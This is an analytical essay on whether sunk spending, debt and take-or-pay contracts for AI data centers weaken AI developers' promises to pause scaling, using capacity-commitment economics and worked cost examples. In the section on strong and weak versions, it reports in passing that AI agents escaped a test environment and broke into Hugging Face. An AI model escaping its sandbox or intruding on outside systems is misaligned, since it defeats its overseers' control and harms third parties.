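# Sunk compute spending and debt as commitments to keep scaling AI

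## The argument that AI spending rules out a pause

AI companies and their suppliers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips since 2023. At first they paid mostly with cash from their older businesses, but by 2026 they were increasingly using borrowed money. Some of these companies have also made pause commitments, which are promises to stop or delay training or releasing more capable models if certain dangers appear. Some people argue that the spending has undercut these promises, because a company that must keep paying for data centers needs the revenue it expects from better models and so will keep scaling (building more capable models with more computing power, data and research effort) whatever it promised.

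On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If heavy spending makes developers unwilling to stop, such a mechanism would have to compel them rather than rely on their promises.

### Who pays whom

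An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses computing power, or compute, for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for users. Customers pay for inference. A single training run is expensive, but its cost is small compared with that of the whole buildout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the compute for a frontier run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation.

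OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies with data centers around the world, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Google and Meta also develop models, so they supply their own compute. Customers and shareholders pay the developer, the developer pays the cloud company, and the cloud company pays chipmakers (Nvidia above all), builders and power suppliers. Lenders mostly finance the cloud company or individual data centers, and are repaid from later rents.

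AI developers and their suppliers are also linked by investments. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described several of these deals to a US Senate committee in June 2026 in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West 2026). Nvidia had announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI alongside a plan for 10 gigawatts of data centers filled with Nvidia systems. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to a sale that lets OpenAI take a 10% stake in AMD. Microsoft owned about 26% of OpenAI, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A pause would reduce both the sales of a supplier in this position and the value of its shares.

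A bond is a loan split into tradable pieces, which the borrower repays with interest on fixed dates. A lease gives a company the use of a building or machine for a set period in return for rent. A covenant is a condition in a loan or bond that gives lenders rights, such as demanding early repayment, if the borrower breaks it. A borrower defaults when it fails to meet the terms of its debt, usually by missing a payment. Lenders may then be able to demand the whole sum or seize what the borrower pledged.

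Fortune (2025) reported that for years landlords financed data centers with their own money and debt and then leased out the space, while hyperscalers also built their own. More of the newer deals use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. West noted that the vehicle's debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet. But the technology company's long-term promise to rent the building persuades lenders to finance the vehicle.

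### Money spent, borrowed and promised

Headline totals for AI investment often combine money a company has already spent, money it has contracted to spend and money it only plans to spend. The argument about pauses depends on distinguishing these, because contracts, unlike plans, cost money to change.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and over $515 billion in the first three quarters, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. AI accounts for about 75% of capital spending in a group that also includes Oracle, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference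 Serving Infrastructure* (2026).

Spending plans go beyond existing commitments but are less binding. In May 2026, the rating agency Moody's projected that six companies would have capital spending of $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*. The companies are not obliged to spend these amounts. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its own forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

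Borrowing has grown faster than spending. In November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the amount for 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings. Five of the big technology companies issued about $121 billion in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020 (Fortune, 2026). Around the start of October, the Bank gave a wider count of AI debt, which had already reached about $450 billion for the year, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). Companies are borrowing more partly because they are running short of cash. In one quarter of 2026, Google's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, turned negative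 for the first time since the company went public in 2004, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

The largest figures count money that companies have committed to pay, rather than money they have already spent. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. That sum includes issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It measures obligations and does not estimate losses. It covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Much of such a total can lie in the future. Lichtenberg reported that in May 2026 the three largest hyperscalers had $209 billion of lease obligations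 on their books and another $379 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

Developers have also committed to future spending. West put OpenAI's announced deals at over a trillion dollars, including $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. Adding these to the $4 trillion would count the same data centers more than once. OpenAI's deal with Oracle is a future expense for OpenAI and future revenue for Oracle, and Oracle can cite the deal when it signs its own contracts for buildings and chips.

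### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The spending cannot be undone.
2. A pause would destroy much of the value of what the money bought.
3. Payments fall due whether or not scaling continues, and failing to pay hurts the people who decide.
4. Rivals and governments know this and act on it.

Conclusion: a developer's promise to pause loses credibility, because the developer would not want to keep it when the time came.

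The claim that the spending cannot be undone treats it as a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. That description fits the $515 billion better than the $4 trillion. Even a chip that a company has paid for is only partly a sunk cost, since the company may be able to resell it, although the price would be low if every owner tried to sell during the same pause. A company that has signed a contract but not yet paid may be able to cancel or renegotiate, at a cost.

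Past spending would influence a clear-headed company only if a pause lowered the value of its assets, so the argument also has to show that a pause would do this. Chips age quickly and loans run for years, so a data center's economic life may turn out shorter than the life of its financing (*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026). A year of idling would use up a large part of that short life. It is much less clear that a pause would idle the chips. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that developers could spend less on training and turn their compute to inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case." They also cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. An owner who counts on better models to close that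 gap has reason to fear a pause, but if nothing will close it, the assets will lose their value with or without one.

Debt and contracts also set dates by which developers need the money. Many developers' agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that much of the bill for deals signed in 2025 and 2026 comes due in 2027 and 2028, because payment generally starts on delivery and a very large data center takes 24 to 36 months to build. A developer that paused in 2027 would do so just as its bills rose. It matters here whether a pause would hurt the people who decide on it, because a company could in principle default and leave its lenders with the loss. But founders and executives usually hold shares, and lenders get paid before shareholders do.

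These considerations concern what one company wants, and the step about rivals and governments adds a problem of trust. A competitor that expects a developer to break its promise has no reason to hold back in return, and a government that fears the economic damage may not order a stop. Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026) reported that Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, predicted on CNBC in October 2026 that a moratorium on data center construction would put the United States in recession. A pause in training new models could let that construction continue.

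### A strong and a weak version

People who say that the money has made a pause unrealistic may mean that a pause is now impossible, or only that it costs more than it would have without the spending. A simple inequality separates the two. Let *B* be the benefit that a developer's leaders see in pausing, chiefly the harm they would avoid. Let *C* be what a pause would cost them if the company had no data centers to pay for: lost customers, lost staff, lost ground to rivals. Let *S* be the extra cost that past spending, debt and contracts add. The developer pauses when

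*B* > *C* + *S*.

The weak version of the argument is that *S* is greater than zero. In that case, the spending changes the decision only when *B* lies between *C* and *C* + *S*, where the danger looks bad enough to stop a debt-free company but not an indebted one. The strong version is that *C* + *S* exceeds *B* in every situation likely to arise. Supporting it requires an estimate of *S*. A multi-trillion-dollar spending total doesn't provide one because it doesn't measure how much of the money a pause would put at risk.

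The claim that AI spending makes a pause impossible is false if taken literally. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A defender could reply that a partial pause leaves almost no investment idle, and that the claim was always about a pause long enough to cost the revenue that lenders and landlords are counting on. That reply is fair, but it narrows the claim to pauses of a certain length and scope.

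The weak version is more plausible, but it could still be false. Training is an avoidable cost, so a developer short of cash might welcome a pause, particularly if its rivals paused too. For such a developer, *S* could be negative. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on developers, but adds that public evidence does not establish cost pressure as the motive for the recent calls to slow down. Past spending gives a company a reason to run its existing data centers hard, but not by itself a reason to buy more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that keeping up the same rate of improvement takes ever-larger new investments, and that companies may cut these sharply if revenue disappoints.

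Separating *C* from *S* also shows that competition could explain broken promises. In July, experts cited by Fortune (2026) said that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Both points belong to *C*, because they would hold even if the chips had been free. A developer's refusal to pause would therefore be weak evidence that debt was the cause, unless companies with heavy obligations refused more often than companies without them.

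### Who has made the argument

The argument seems to have no standard statement. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause* comes nearest. It is a June 2026 post by an account called marcom, and it ends with an advertisement for a technology firm, PalTech. The post notes that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism three days after filing confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion. It then argues that $7.6 trillion of infrastructure commitments over five years will make a pause cost more than any national government is prepared to absorb. "Every data centre that breaks ground represents an economic constituency against slowdown," the post reads. This is close to the strong version of the argument, but the post gives no source for the $7.6 trillion. It also leaves out debt, and relies instead on the political claim that people who profit from construction will oppose a halt.

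In September 2026 a reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble, damage the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that this reasoning holds the rest of the economy fixed, when the resources now going into AI would go to other uses. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, drew on the historian Frank Uekötter's idea of path dependence, in which past decisions limit later choices, and suggested that governments might bail the industry out because AI is useful to them for surveillance. A bailout would keep the data centers running even if their owners could not pay.

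The part of the argument about debt comes from writers on AI finance, who are usually worried about something other than a pause. West warned the Senate that if its revenue falls short, OpenAI will fail to meet its obligations to companies that have similar arrangements with one another. Interconnected discussed a case closer to a pause, local bans on data center construction. It argued that each delay postpones revenue while the debt still comes due, so companies may have to borrow more, or for longer. A pause in training could cause the same problem, but only if it cut revenue the way an unbuilt data center does.

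The theory that would connect these pieces comes from older fields. Industrial economists have studied how irreversible investment in capacity changes a firm's later decisions, corporate finance has models of how debt changes owners' choices, and game theory explains when a promise is credible.

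## How irreversible capacity commits a firm

A promise or threat is credible if the person who made it would want to carry it out when the time came. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a negotiator can gain by arranging this in advance. The negotiator gives up options in a way that the other side can see and nobody can reverse. One of Schelling's examples is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so the buyer cannot convincingly refuse to pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

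In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used the old military example of an army burning the bridge behind it. An attacker who might have kept advancing in the hope that the army would retreat now has to plan for a fight, because the army has no other choice. Schelling added that destroying an option creates an intention as well as displaying one. AI companies may never have meant their data centers as a signal, but the buildings and chips change which choices are profitable for them later. If this makes it more believable that a company will keep scaling, it also makes a promise to stop less believable.

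Schelling also saw a weakness in commitments by contract. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet. People can agree to reverse the payments a contract requires, but they can't undo burning a bridge. By this reasoning, a signed agreement to rent computing power binds a company less tightly than a data center it has already paid for.

### From idle capacity to usable capacity

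Spence (1977) applied the idea to industry. He argued that an established firm can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, some of which may sit idle until a newcomer appears. This strategy works partly because the investment is irreversible. Economists call it capacity precommitment. A firm builds irreversible capacity before its rivals decide, so that producing heavily later becomes its best choice.

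Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a working paper that the *Economic Journal* published in 1980, studied more carefully whether the established firm would switch on its idle plants once a newcomer had arrived. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* lay out his model in three stages. The established firm chooses its capacity, the rival decides whether to enter, and then the firms in the market choose how much to produce. The established firm can add capacity in the last stage but cannot get rid of any. It therefore pays only the running cost for each extra unit within its existing capacity, but must also pay for new capacity to produce more than that.

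In a made-up example, the price is 120 minus total output. A unit of capacity costs 30, produces one unit of output and costs nothing to run.

Suppose first that neither of two firms can build capacity before the other. If its rival makes *q* units, a firm that makes *x* units earns *x*(90 − *q* − *x*) after paying for its capacity. It earns the most when *x* = (90 − *q*)/2. When each firm makes 30 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 900.

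If one firm builds 45 units before the other chooses, the rival's best reply is (90 − 45)/2, or 22.5 units. The price falls to 52.5, the first firm earns 1,012.5 and the rival earns 506.25.

The rival has good reason to expect the builder to run all 45 units. The builder's last unit sells for 52.5, but it also lowers the price of all the others, so it adds only about 7.5 to revenue. A firm that still had to pay 30 for that unit would not produce it. The builder has already paid, so it gains the 7.5 by producing it. If the builder could return capacity for a full refund, it would return 11.25 units. The rival would foresee this, and both firms would end up producing 30 units each again.

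Capacity commits the builder only up to a point. Once it is built and costs nothing more to use, the builder's best output is (120 − *q*)/2, where *q* is the rival's output. Each firm is responding best to the other when the builder makes 50 and the rival makes 20. Making more than 50 would then lower the builder's revenue. A firm that built 60 would therefore leave 10 units idle once the rival was in the market, and the rival can work this out.

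| Capacity built first | Builder's output | Rival's output | Price | Builder's profit | Rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 45 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 700 | 400 |

The same numbers illustrate where Spence and Dixit disagree. Suppose that entering the market also costs the rival a fixed 100. If the rival believed that the established firm would run 70 units, it could earn at most 100, by making 10 units. That would only cover the cost of entry, so it would have no reason to enter. The established firm would then sell 60 units by itself, keep 10 idle and earn 1,500. But if the rival did enter, the established firm would cut back to 50 units, and the rival would make 20 and clear 300 after its entry cost, so the threat to run 70 would not keep it out. If entry costs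 441 instead, a smaller capacity of 48 is enough to deter the rival. The established firm would run all 48 units whether or not the rival came, consistent with Dixit's result that no capacity sits idle.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Holding idle capacity to deter entry*, replied that this result depends on the shape of demand. In the example, each unit the rival sells makes the established firm want to sell less. If demand is very convex, meaning that the price drops steeply at first and then levels off, the rival's sales can make the established firm want to sell more. If a 1% price cut always raises total sales by 2%, for instance, this happens whenever the established firm has more than two-thirds of the market. It would then bring idle plants into use after entry, so Spence's threat would be believable. Allen, Kovenock and colleagues (1995), in *Capacity Precommitment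 as a Barrier to Entry*, found that idle capacity can also arise when firms choose their capacity first and then compete on price.

For AI, this dispute matters mainly to people who think companies are overbuilding to deter competitors. Both sides agree that a firm will run capacity it has already paid for, even if it would not buy that capacity today. The argument about pauses relies only on this point.

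### When demand collapses

The models above are about keeping rivals out, but the same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to stop. Suppose demand falls so far that the price is 25 minus output, and only one firm is left to serve the market. A firm that has yet to buy capacity stays out, because even the first unit would sell for less than the 30 it costs. The firm that already owns 45 units of capacity makes 12.5 units, sells them at 12.5 each and takes in 156.25. That is a terrible return on the 1,350 it spent on capacity, but closing would bring in nothing. The firm continues because producing is now cheap, so it is not committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is to continue because one has already spent a lot.

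The owner also leaves 32.5 units idle and will not replace the others as they wear out. When the last of them fails, the owner is in the same position as the firm that never built.

A firm's commitment also depends on what it could get for its capacity elsewhere. *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?* (Cabral and Ross, 2007) models a newcomer that pays an entry cost *K*, of which a share *s* is sunk. The newcomer leaves if the (1 − *s*)*K* it would recover is more than it would earn by staying. The higher *s* is, the more the established firm has to produce to drive the newcomer out, and above a critical level of *s* the established firm stops trying. Cabral and Ross pointed to Archer Daniels Midland, which entered the market for the amino acid lysine in 1989 by building a plant three times the size of the next largest in the world. Its rivals ended up fixing prices with it until US prosecutors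 intervened. New airlines, which have low sunk costs, often leave when established carriers respond aggressively.

### Chips, buildings and power connections

In these models, spending on capacity commits a firm if it is irreversible, visible to others and made before they act, and if it lowers the later cost of continuing. AI infrastructure meets some of these conditions better than others.

Capacity commits a firm to keep running it only if the firm can't recover too much of the purchase price by selling it. In the worked example, the builder paid 30 for each of its 45 units, and the last unit adds 7.5 to revenue. If the builder could resell units for more than 7.5, a quarter of what it paid, it would sell some rather than run all 45. If it could resell them for half of what it paid, it could credibly promise to run at most 40.

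Most of a chip's cost is upfront. The cost formula and figures in Matsuoka (2026), *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, imply that the purchase makes up about 86% of the full cost of serving models on Nvidia's GB300, a chip that data center owners were buying in 2026. Power and operations make up about 14%. But a buyer can recover some of the purchase cost by renting the chips out. Matsuoka reports that xAI, which develops the Grok models, leased its entire Colossus 1 data center, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. An owner with a tenant like that can stop using its chips for its own models and still get paid. During a shared pause, owners could not all do this unless the tenants had a use for the chips that the pause allowed.

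A data center building cannot move, though its tenant can change. A power connection may be the easiest of the three to transfer to another user. Matsuoka treats nearly all data center sites as short of power. In a shortage, a site with a connection is valuable to many possible users, so the connection gives its owner little reason to keep running AI. The connection's value would fall if an industry-wide pause ended the shortage.

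The effect of a firm's investment on its rivals depends on whether they can see it. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, measured the strategic part of an investment by comparing it with what the firm would have invested if its rival could not observe it. Data centers are hard to hide, and listed companies report their capital spending every quarter. Outsiders have much more trouble seeing how a company divides its chips between training and inference, which a rival would most want to know if the company claimed to have paused. Hidden capacity still lowers its owner's cost of continuing, so a secret data center could make a company less willing to pause without affecting anyone's trust in its promise to do so.

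The models fit the AI industry less well on timing. Allen and colleagues traced some of capacity's power to deter rivals to the time it takes to build. A very large data center takes two to three years to build, which gives an early builder a head start. But the largest AI companies have been building at the same time. In the example, two firms that choose at the same time earn 900 each and neither gains from moving first, though both still end up with capacity they will want to run.

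The last condition is that the spending lowers the later cost of continuing, which it does only while the capital lasts. Eaton and Lipsey (1980), in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, argued that capital's power to keep rivals out depends critically on its durability. Once a machine is near the end of its life, its owner will soon have to pay the full cost of staying in the market, like anyone else. They found that to hold its position, a firm often has to replace capital sooner than it would if it cared only about cost.

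Chips do not commit a firm for long. Matsuoka spreads their cost over four years. If a company bought the same number of chips in each of the last four years and scrapped each one after four years, halting purchases for one year would shrink its fleet by a quarter. Many chips will physically last longer, but their commercial value depends on what newer chips can do. To stay committed through its chips, a company must therefore keep buying them, and it can decline each new purchase. Buildings and power connections, by contrast, can outlast several generations of chips.

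### Old chips against new ones

Matsuoka's July 2026 paper, a scenario model of the AI industry, contains a modern version of the advantage that Dixit described. To generate text, a chip has to read an AI model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so he measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved. A newcomer that bought Nvidia GB300s in 2026 would have a full cost of about $0.174 per petabyte. That is 3.2 times the roughly $0.054 that an owner of older H100s pays to run them after writing off their purchase price.

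He projects that this gap will narrow to 1.9 times in 2027, when a better generation of chips arrives, and then widen to between three and four times by 2029–30 as companies finish paying off their more recent fleets. An owner of old chips could use what economists call limit pricing, setting a price between the two costs that earns it a profit but leaves any newcomer with a loss for the life of its hardware.

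The threefold gap compares one firm's running cost with a newcomer's full cost, which is the right comparison until the newcomer buys its chips. After that, both firms are committed to using what they have, so their running costs should be compared. Matsuoka's formula puts the running cost of a GB300 at about $0.025 per petabyte, less than half that of an H100. A newcomer that had already paid for GB300s would therefore keep running them at prices that forced an H100 owner to switch its chips off.

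These are projections from assumed prices. Real costs per token (the small pieces of text that models produce) vary widely with how busy the chips are, so even a paid-off fleet is expensive per token when it has few customers. Matsuoka cites a study that found costs ranging from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens on identical H100s, depending on use and on how quickly requests arrived.

Even chips that cover their running costs may not stay in service. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100, so where power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that would move more data in a new one. Matsuoka calculates that once memory prices return to normal, an owner should replace H100s with Rubin chips whenever customers pay more than about $0.11 per petabyte, about twice what the H100s cost to run. Old chips also serve the largest models poorly. A model the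 size of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model released in June 2026, needs roughly ten H100s just to hold its parameters but only three GB300s. Matsuoka finds that paid-off fleets have their greatest advantage with smaller models, so owning such a fleet gives a firm a reason to sell cheap inference for years but only a weak reason to stay at the frontier.

### How often firms use capacity as a threat

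The use of capacity to deter entry is better established in theory than in practice. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) used statistical models and individual cases to study investment in 38 chemical product industries. It found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. They and the newcomers generally invested in similar ways, which would be unlikely if capacity were an important deterrent. This is evidence against Spence's theory that firms hold idle plants to deter entry. It does not show whether chemical firms kept running the plants they had, which is the part of the theory that a pause in AI scaling would test.

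Later research has found more strategic behaviour, but mostly in prices and advertising. Ellison (2022) reviews several examples in *Strategic Investment*. Airlines cut fares on a route when Southwest Airlines was about to serve the airports at both ends. Among 63 drugs about to lose patent protection, companies advertised least in markets of fairly modest size, where holding down demand was most likely to deter a generic rival, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. A 2012 study of cement did examine capacity, but its author assumed that firms responded to the threat of entry rather than testing this.

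Dow Chemical dominated American magnesium production for decades. When several firms planned to enter the market in the 1960s, Dow announced spare capacity, restarted idle equipment and promised some customers a schedule of price cuts. The tactics seem to have worked. But Lieberman (2000), in *The Magnesium Industry in Transition*, points out that Dow was using capacity that the US government had built during the Second World War. Dow never built spare capacity as a deterrent when it had to pay the full price itself. It announced a new plant in the Pacific Northwest in 1967, built part of it and then put construction on hold.

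In the early 1970s Dow changed its strategy, raising prices, moving its magnesium researchers to other work and choosing not to expand or even renew its plants. It kept producing magnesium in Texas for more than 20 years. In 1998, after cheap imports had hurt the business and lightning and floods had damaged its last magnesium plant, Dow closed the plant and left the industry. Its sunk investment may well have kept it producing, but did not make it invest again.

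### Running, building and training

The models of Spence and Dixit show how a firm becomes committed to using its capacity, but not that it becomes committed to building more or to training stronger models. Dow's history illustrates this distinction, which the argument about AI tends to obscure.

In the worked example, a firm that owns 45 units gains about 7.5 from its last unit, so it will not pay 30 for another. If demand grows so that the price is 150 minus output, and the rival stays at 22.5 units, the owner wants 48.75 units and buys 3.75 more. A firm starting from nothing would also want 48.75 units, so the growth in demand causes the new purchase, and the past purchase only makes it smaller.

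Half-finished projects are an exception. Suppose that 10 of the 30 per unit pays for the building and power connection and the other 20 for chips. After demand collapses and the price becomes 25 minus output, a firm with no assets stays out. A firm with empty buildings has only 20 left to pay per unit, so it finishes 2.5 units. It might do the same each time a set of chips wears out, because it would still have the building. Past spending can therefore cause new spending, and AI companies have many data centers under construction. But this gives a company no reason to start another site, only to finish what it has started if the remaining cost is low enough.

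Owning chips makes training cheaper when they would otherwise stand idle, because a training run then costs little more than the electricity and staff. If customers would have used the chips, the company gives up that revenue. Ownership is therefore a reason to keep the chips busy with whatever work pays best, whether that is training or serving customers. Stronger models also tend to need more computing power than the company has. Matsuoka puts the cost of a frontier training run at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026, above the *International AI Safety Report*'s $500 million, and expects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, most of which is not yet sunk.

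Large future costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market can weaken the commitment created by its past spending. Bagwell and Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996) adds to Dixit's model a fixed cost that a firm pays only if it stays in the market. A newcomer with enough capacity can then sometimes drive the established firm out, and the larger this cost, the more the established firm must limit its own capacity to prevent that. A developer that must keep paying for new models to hold on to its customers has such a cost, which gives it a reason to consider leaving even though its data centers give it a reason to stay.

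Sunk capacity can still give a firm a reason to train a better model, but only if training can raise demand, which the classic models take as given. Suppose demand has collapsed to 25 minus output, and a better model would restore it to 120 minus output for whichever single firm had trained it. A firm that already owned 45 units of mostly idle capacity would increase its revenue from 156.25 to 3,375, a gain of about 3,219. A newcomer would gain only 2,025 after buying the capacity it needed. The existing owner would therefore pay more for the better model, because it already has the capacity to serve the restored demand.

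This is better support for the claim that past spending drives scaling than anything in Spence or Dixit. How strong it is depends on how much revenue a company would lose by keeping its current models. If customers kept paying for those models during a pause, and no rival offered them something better, the company's chips would stay busy and it would have less to gain from training new ones.

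## What different kinds of pause would strand

One objection to the argument is that sunk costs give nobody a reason to continue. If a developer has paid $10 billion for a data center, that money is gone whether the developer pauses or carries on. Training the next model to avoid wasting it would be the sunk cost fallacy.

That is correct, but it doesn't make a pause free. The developer bought the data center to earn income, and a pause may give some of that income up. The cost of a pause is the income the company forgoes, minus the costs it avoids, minus what its assets earn in their next best use:

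*L* = *F* − *A* − *U*

*L* is the cost of the pause, *F* is the forgone income, *A* is the avoidable costs and *U* is the earnings from the next best use. All four are future amounts, and the formula does not include the $10 billion. They cover the years after the pause ends too, because a model that is late this winter may mean fewer customers next winter.

Past spending affects the result through *A*. A developer that has not yet bought its chips can skip the purchase if it pauses. One that has bought them, or has signed a take-or-pay contract for them, saves little more than the electricity. Dixit's established firm keeps its plants running for the same reason. Two developers with the same models and customers could therefore face different costs of pausing. The gap between them is the cost of the chips the pause makes unnecessary, minus whatever those chips can earn in other uses. In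 the earlier inequality, *B* > *C* + *S*, this gap is the part of *S* that comes from compute rather than from debt. It is zero if other uses cover the chips' full cost, however much the company has spent.

### Why past spending still sways people

People often let sunk costs influence them anyway. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive dividing up a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million and then learned how it had done. Others inherited a predecessor's choice. Everyone then had another $20 million to divide. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the earlier choice less than $10 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment. He thought people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it.

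In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found that spending can have this effect even when nobody has a past decision to defend. They asked people to imagine that a company had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a radar-evading plane when a rival brought out a better one. About 85% would have spent the last $1 million to finish it. When the researchers left out the earlier spending and asked only about putting $1 million into such a plane, 17% said yes. Arkes and Blumer also gave random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theater. Those who paid full price went to about a quarter more plays in the first half of the season, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second half.

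Staw found escalation in people who had made the first choice themselves, and the executives who chose to build on a huge scale still run most of the big AI companies. But Staw's subjects were students dividing imaginary money, so they are weak evidence of how a board that answers to shareholders would act. Escalation is also more likely to make a company finish a training run it has begun than start another.

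Sunk costs can influence a rational company too. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, 2010) points out that past spending can contain information about how close a project is to success, and that someone who has used up a budget may no longer be able to afford the alternative. It also discusses reputation, since people cooperate more readily with someone known for finishing things. An AI developer asks chipmakers and power companies to build for it years in advance. If it dropped an order during a pause, its next supplier might want more money up front. That is a future loss, so it belongs in *F*, although it exists only because of what the company did in the past.

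A reputation for caution can also be valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If so, a developer that broke a promise to pause would find it harder to hire. Nobody has measured which of these reputations is worth more to an AI company.

### One developer, four pauses

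The formula gives very different results for four kinds of pause. A developer can delay a single training run, cap the capability of the models it trains at an agreed level, keep training but stop releasing new models, or shut down the services that customers already use.

Suppose a developer owes $40 billion a year for compute whatever happens, and uses $30 billion of it for research and $10 billion to serve customers. Over the coming year, its existing models would bring in $70 billion and new ones another $30 billion. If it used all its research chips that year to serve more customers with its existing models, those chips would earn an extra $12 billion, far less than the $30 billion they cost. Stopping all research would save $6 billion in other expenses, such as data and contractors. Closing its services would save $8 billion.

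- A six-week delay to a run that uses half of the research chips makes the income from new models six weeks late, which costs about $3.5 billion. The idle chips earn $0.7 billion from customers in the meantime.
- A year-long cap stops half of the research. The other half still improves the models within the limit and brings in $10 billion of the $30 billion.
- A year without releases costs the whole $30 billion. Research carries on as before, so the developer saves nothing and has no spare chips to put to other uses.
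- A year without any services costs all $100 billion of income, and the chips that served customers have nothing else to do.

| Pause ($ billion) | Income forgone | Costs avoided | Next best use | Cost of the pause | Part due to committed compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay one training run by six weeks | 3.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Cap capability for a year | 20 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
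| Release no new models for a year | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Shut down services for a year | 100 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 10 |

The last column compares this developer with one that could hand back its unused chips and stop paying for them. Under the cap, the more flexible developer would save $15 billion by handing back chips but give up the $6 billion it could have earned with them, so the cap would cost it $2 billion rather than $11 billion. Committed compute accounts for most of the cost of the cap but none of the cost of withholding new models, so the most expensive pauses are not necessarily the ones that past spending makes harder.

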